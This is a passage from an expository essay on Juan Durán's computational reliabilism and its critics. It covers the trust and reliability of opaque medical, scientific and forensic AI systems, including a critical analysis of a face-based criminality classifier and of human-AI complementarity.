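Sometimes a relevant check is missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. In such cases Durán relies on debate among the people concerned, who can override an earlier judgement of reliability. He calls this a partial return to a human-centred epistemology, which is very different from the 2017 attempt to keep people out of the analysis. He wants doctors to cross-check only critical outputs, though they would still need a way to recognise those.

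Durán's later change in what he means by "reliable" may do more to answer Humphreys. In the 2018 paper, reliability could mean either a long-run frequency of success or a propensity to succeed. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán prefers the propensity and says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He follows William Alston, who counts a method as reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases arose.

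The Ariane software had an excellent track record, but its propensity made it unreliable for Ariane 5 from the start, because it would fail on any flight that exceeded the limit. So it was an unreliable process that had been lucky, rather than a reliable one that made a rare mistake. Durán says the choice between frequency and propensity doesn't matter for his chapter's purposes, but it matters considerably for this objection.

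The propensity reading has drawbacks. Nobody can observe a propensity directly, and someone has to choose the appropriate range of cases, since the same software is reliable over Ariane 4 flights but not over Ariane 5 flights. This reading also does not resolve Humphreys's point about severity, because a program with a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic error is reliable either way. Durán replies that Humphreys expects more than any epistemology can provide, but admits that his own conditions probably do not cover every case.

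Schmidt and Blatt deal with severity more directly by letting the required success rate rise with the moral stakes. In a well-known example they use, you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you decide to deposit a cheque tomorrow instead of queuing today. If a mistake would cost you a small fine, it seems natural to say that you know the bank will be open. If a mistake would be disastrous, you should check the opening hours first. Philosophers disagree about whether practical stakes can affect knowledge like this. If they can, a program with a given error rate might be reliable enough to sort holiday photographs but not to identify suspects. Schmidt and Blatt would also set separate limits for false positives and false negatives.

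### The people who use the results

Schmidt and Blatt also object to the claim that the reliable process *m* is the simulation itself, because a person still has to form a belief about the simulation's output. They work with KIARA, a project developing a robot that helps emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may see no room for doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed for solid objects, and gamma rays can mask alpha or beta rays. A police officer who doesn't know this could form a dangerous false belief from a map that works as intended.

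So the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another. This seems right, and the 2018 definition needs the amendment. Durán now says the process includes the wider setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm, but Schmidt and Blatt complain that he does not work out the consequences. Most users also cannot assess the four sources themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, with access to the main design choices and the problems the developers foresee.

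Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, asks who is responsible when an AI system's output is wrong. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them. On the view Koskinen defends, this trust is more than the reliance we place on a machine, which can disappoint us but not betray us. When scientists use an instrument they do not understand, they normally trust somebody who does and who can answer for it, but no such person exists for an essentially opaque AI system. Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but that they do not distinguish trust from reliance or address responsibility.

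That is a fair complaint about a paper called *Grounds for Trust*. The four sources are part of an answer, because colleagues can hold an engineer responsible for a careless validation, and certifiers could answer for their certificates. But Koskinen is also concerned about value judgements built into how a system works, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real cases. If such a trade-off is set during training in a way nobody can inspect, the people who tested the program can vouch for its error rates without having made that choice.

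## Work at Delft on medical AI and machine learning

Doctors usually have to act on a result, so questions about responsibility and value judgements arise quickly in medicine. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Karin Jongsma of University Medical Center Utrecht take up these questions and defend medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect. One of their examples is a program that detects skin cancer in medical images. A doctor can often check its diagnosis but cannot say how the program arrived at it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had urged people to stop using such programs for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead.

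Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its output, and that showing how the algorithm works is not enough by itself. A doctor who is justified in believing the output still has to decide what to do.

### Explaining one program with another

Supporters of transparency want to justify an output by showing how the algorithm's inner workings produced it. In practice, researchers often build a second program, an "interpretable predictor", that relates the black box's output to features people understand. For skin cancer, it might link the size, shape and colour of a mole to the diagnosis of melanoma. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe that the second program describes the first correctly. The second program could ignore important variables and still produce a convincing heat map. A third program could check the second, but it would raise the same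 question.

This regress seems easier to stop than Durán and Jongsma suggest. Researchers can run the interpretable predictor on thousands of cases and count how often it agrees with the black box. That is the kind of evidence computational reliabilism recommends, so the argument does show that explanations have to be reliable too. But it does not affect Rudin's proposal to use a model that people can read in the first place. They suspect that this would defeat the purpose of having AI, but that depends on how much less accurate the readable model is, which is likely to vary by task.

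Durán and Jongsma use the example of an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can be justified in believing a dose is right because the system is reliable, and they judge its reliability by the four sources from the 2018 paper. Durán and Jongsma give most attention to expert knowledge, partly because a system can be reliable in one hospital and less so in another. They cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

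They also suggest adding transparency to the list of sources and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

### From a diagnosis to a decision

Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, but they disagree about which risk to accept, and more evidence of the algorithm's reliability would not settle that disagreement.

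An algorithm might rank treatments by how long they prolong life, while a patient values avoiding pain more. Durán and Jongsma therefore recommend that the system offer several suitable treatments and that either the system or the doctor explain the risks. They also think doctors can be responsible for using a system they do not fully understand, as they already are with MRI scanners.

### Objections and a partial reply

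The journal published several commentaries. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noticed the inconsistency about transparency and asked how it relates to trustworthiness. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answered that computational reliabilism is a genuine alternative that does not require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings, but they did not withdraw or explain the word "necessary".

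Véliz and colleagues also worry about automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision-support system is. They suggest that transparency might offer some protection, because doctors could retrace a recommendation and others could hold them more accountable. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma agree that how doctors use these systems needs more study, but they propose training as the remedy, so that doctors can tell whether an output is reasonable, understand the input data and notice when their own skills decline. Both remedies are plausible, but neither side offers evidence that its remedy works.

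Another objection is that an algorithm's predictions can become wrong as conditions change. An algorithm might correctly learn to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overdiagnose people who live there, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have become dangerous. Once a tumour is gone, it is hard to tell that the operation was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised controlled trials would reveal the problem.

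The reply does not discuss this case, but it says that people can add to the list of reliability indicators, such as measures of uncertainty, which another commentator had raised. A randomised trial could also be added, because it tests an algorithm from the outside. It would have to be recent, since a trial from before the factory closed would support the wrong conclusion.

Véliz and colleagues' objection about hidden values is harder to answer. If a black box recommends chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to find out whether the recommendation is based on the assumption that a longer life is worth more pain. A list of treatments helps only if the patient knows which values determine the ranking.

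Andrea Ferrario, who works in Zürich, responded to the 2021 paper with a proposal that would help here, called "design publicity". Developers would disclose a system's goals and values, how they turned these into code, how well the system performs, and how retraining changes its results. For example, patients could see how older versions of a skin-lesion classifier had classified their lesion. Developers can disclose all this without explaining what happens inside the network, so the proposal is more an addition to the 2021 paper than an objection. The published reply does not mention it.

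### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán developed the list further in *Beyond transparency*, a 2026 chapter in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, a volume he edited with his Delft colleague Giorgia Pozzi. In the chapter, he sorts reliability indicators into three types. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data for existing drugs that might help COVID-19 patients and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

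| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example from BenevolentAI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Handling of data, choice of design, testing, treatment of errors | A search method with a good record on this kind of data |
| Scientific practice | Theories, concepts and expert knowledge that people build into the system | A graph that links diseases, genes and drugs |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by scientists and others | A dispute over whether baricitinib weakens patients' defences against other viruses |

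The dispute made the researchers more cautious about recommending baricitinib for patients with weak immune systems. Durán counts this as part of what makes the system reliable. But clinical trials also tested the drug, and anyone who trusts it because of the trials no longer depends much on BenevolentAI. The system's reliability matters more earlier, when researchers decide which drugs are worth testing.

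Durán thinks that a system can perform well technically and rest on sound science, yet still be unreliable. In one case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but asthma patients had received different care, and doctors tend to assume that such predictions compare patients who receive the same care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home could have endangered people with asthma. The case also supports transparency, because someone reading an interpretable model could spot the strange rule about asthma, while testing accuracy on similar patients would not reveal it.

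The chapter does not rank the indicators in general, whereas the 2018 paper ranked verification and validation above expert knowledge. Durán says their weight depends on the context and the community, and admits he leaves conflicts between them unresolved. This makes the theory a more realistic account of how scientists work, but two careful people could apply it to the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

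### The face classifier

Durán's main example of accuracy without reliability is a program for telling criminals from other people by their faces. Wu and Zhang (2016) reprint their study of it, with a reply to critics, in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. Of these, 730 showed convicted criminals or wanted suspects, and 1,126 showed other men, whose pictures came from the internet. They trained four classifiers and tested them on photographs not used in training. The best was a convolutional neural network, a common type of program for recognising images.

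The network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.9540. Durán's chapter treats this second number as the share of faces classified correctly, and so gives the accuracy as about 95%. In fact the AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a random criminal} > \text{score of a random non-criminal})$$

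Here a higher score means the network rates a face as more likely to be a criminal's. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off score and the mix of photographs. A program that labelled every man in this collection a non-criminal would be right 60.7% of the time.

Wu and Zhang then assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and retrained the classifiers. Average accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that the original result did not come from overfitting, where a program learns quirks of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

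This test is weaker than it looks, because no program can predict random labels for photographs it has not seen, however badly it overfits. Anyone should therefore expect a result near 50%. The test also cannot show what the network learned from the real labels. The criminals' pictures were government identity portraits, while companies and other organisations had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. To hide traces of different cameras, Wu and Zhang added visible noise to the images, and the network still scored 76.88%. But such noise would not remove a difference in expression, and some critics thought that the non-criminals were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang acknowledge that they did not control for faint expressions or social class, and expect that controlling for class would lower the accuracy.

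Durán's objection would apply even to a perfect set of photographs. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, social conditions and disputed ideas about crime, and the program is not connected to research on any of these. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". The slides for his undated talk *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos* add that the program has to put every face in one of two classes and takes no account of the presumption of innocence.

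A strict reliabilist might ask why this matters if the outputs are usually true. Wu and Zhang's reply to their critics contains a good answer, although they offer it for a different purpose. They take the network to flag 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and they put China's crime rate at 0.36%. The probability that a flagged man is a criminal is then

$$\frac{0.89 \times 0.0036}{0.89 \times 0.0036 + 0.07 \times 0.9964} \approx 0.044$$

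So about 96 of every 100 flagged men would be innocent, even if the network worked as well on the public as on the photographs. The network is fairly reliable at sorting this collection but very unreliable at finding criminals. This distinction also resolves an apparent conflict in Durán's work. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, say the network's accuracy could make it count as reliable, although nobody should trust it, whereas the chapter denies that it is reliable.

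The chapter's criticism of Wu and Zhang is a little harsh, since they strongly oppose any practical use of the program and call it a serious oversight to have treated court convictions as the truth. But in their original paper, they wrongly concluded that the results establish the validity of inferring criminality from faces.

### Trust without transparency

Durán and Pozzi's survey separates trust from reliance, which Koskinen thought the 2018 paper had failed to do. On the view it sets out, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or responsibility. Patients rely on a doctor's training, but they also expect the doctor to act in their interest. Computational reliabilism concerns reliance, so it could succeed completely and still leave open whether anyone can trust an AI system.

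Durán and Pozzi also describe a weakness in the theory, which they call the "tyranny of the few". People rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have may count for too much, and nobody yet knows how many would be enough.

Durán has meanwhile become more hostile to transparency. According to the abstract of his preprint *Against epistemic transparency of algorithms*, which he showed in the Spanish talk, people should abandon transparency as a way of justifying outputs. He gives two reasons, the regress and "bootstrapping". The second seems to be the objection he calls self-justification in the slides of another talk, *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*. There he borrows an example from Rudin about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. For a picture of a husky, the map that supports "husky" is no better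 evidence than the map that supports "transverse flute". Durán concludes that an algorithm's workings cannot justify the output they produced.

They can still be useful to someone who brings outside knowledge. A separate analysis in the face study found that the upper lip was on average 23.4% more curved in the criminals' photographs. Anyone who knows that lips move with a person's expression has a reason to be suspicious. Durán responds to mixed approaches of this kind by saying that the justification may come from the outside information, in which case their supporters have accepted his view. But the suspicion depends on both the general knowledge about lips and the particular finding, so keeping transparency as one indicator among others is more sensible than abandoning it.

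### Forensic evidence and human-AI teams

In 2024 Durán and several colleagues applied computational reliabilism to forensic science. In an example from his Spanish talk, software compares a face in the evidence with the faces of several suspects and ranks them. The technical indicators include validation, redundancy and data quality. Those from scientific practice include well-tested software libraries and biometric methods. As social indicators, Durán lists debates about whether the results apply to a case, and comparison with other evidence such as experts' reports. This task suits software much better than the one Wu and Zhang chose, because whether two pictures show the same person has a definite answer that examiners can investigate in other ways.

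Ferrario has since gone from commentator to co-author. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, assess a person and an AI system together, as a single process. This goes some way towards meeting Schmidt and Blatt's complaint that computational reliabilism neglects the user. Their subject is complementarity, which a team achieves when it makes smaller errors than either member would alone:

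$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

*L* is the average error on a set of cases. If a doctor misdiagnoses 10% of patients, an AI system 8% and the two together 6%, the team achieves complementarity, which is hard to do. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which teams often beat people working alone, but on average did not beat the better of the person and the AI. Showing people explanations did not reliably help, which makes it less likely that transparency will protect doctors from complacency.

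They treat complementarity as a technical indicator that is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A team cannot improve on a perfect AI system, and two very poor performers can achieve complementarity and still be wrong half the time. The improvement also has to be worth its cost:

$$\text{net gain} = \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}}) - L_{\text{team}} - \lambda c$$

Here *c* is the cost of working together and λ is the smallest improvement an institution will accept per unit of cost. In the example, the team lowers the error rate by two percentage points. If this takes five extra minutes per patient and the hospital wants at least half a point per minute, the net gain is 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5, so the collaboration is not worthwhile. The formula does not determine what λ should be. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to state and defend their choice, which at least makes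 the value judgement explicit.

Ferrario and colleagues also advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because institutions would then optimise one relative measure and neglect the rest of the process. For high-stakes uses, they want continued monitoring, incident reports, records of software updates, fresh validation when conditions change, and efforts to maintain users' skills. They consider this in line with the EU AI Act's emphasis on monitoring systems after deployment and documenting changes. Such duties would make an error like the one about the closed factory easier to catch, although somebody would still have to notice that the patients had changed.
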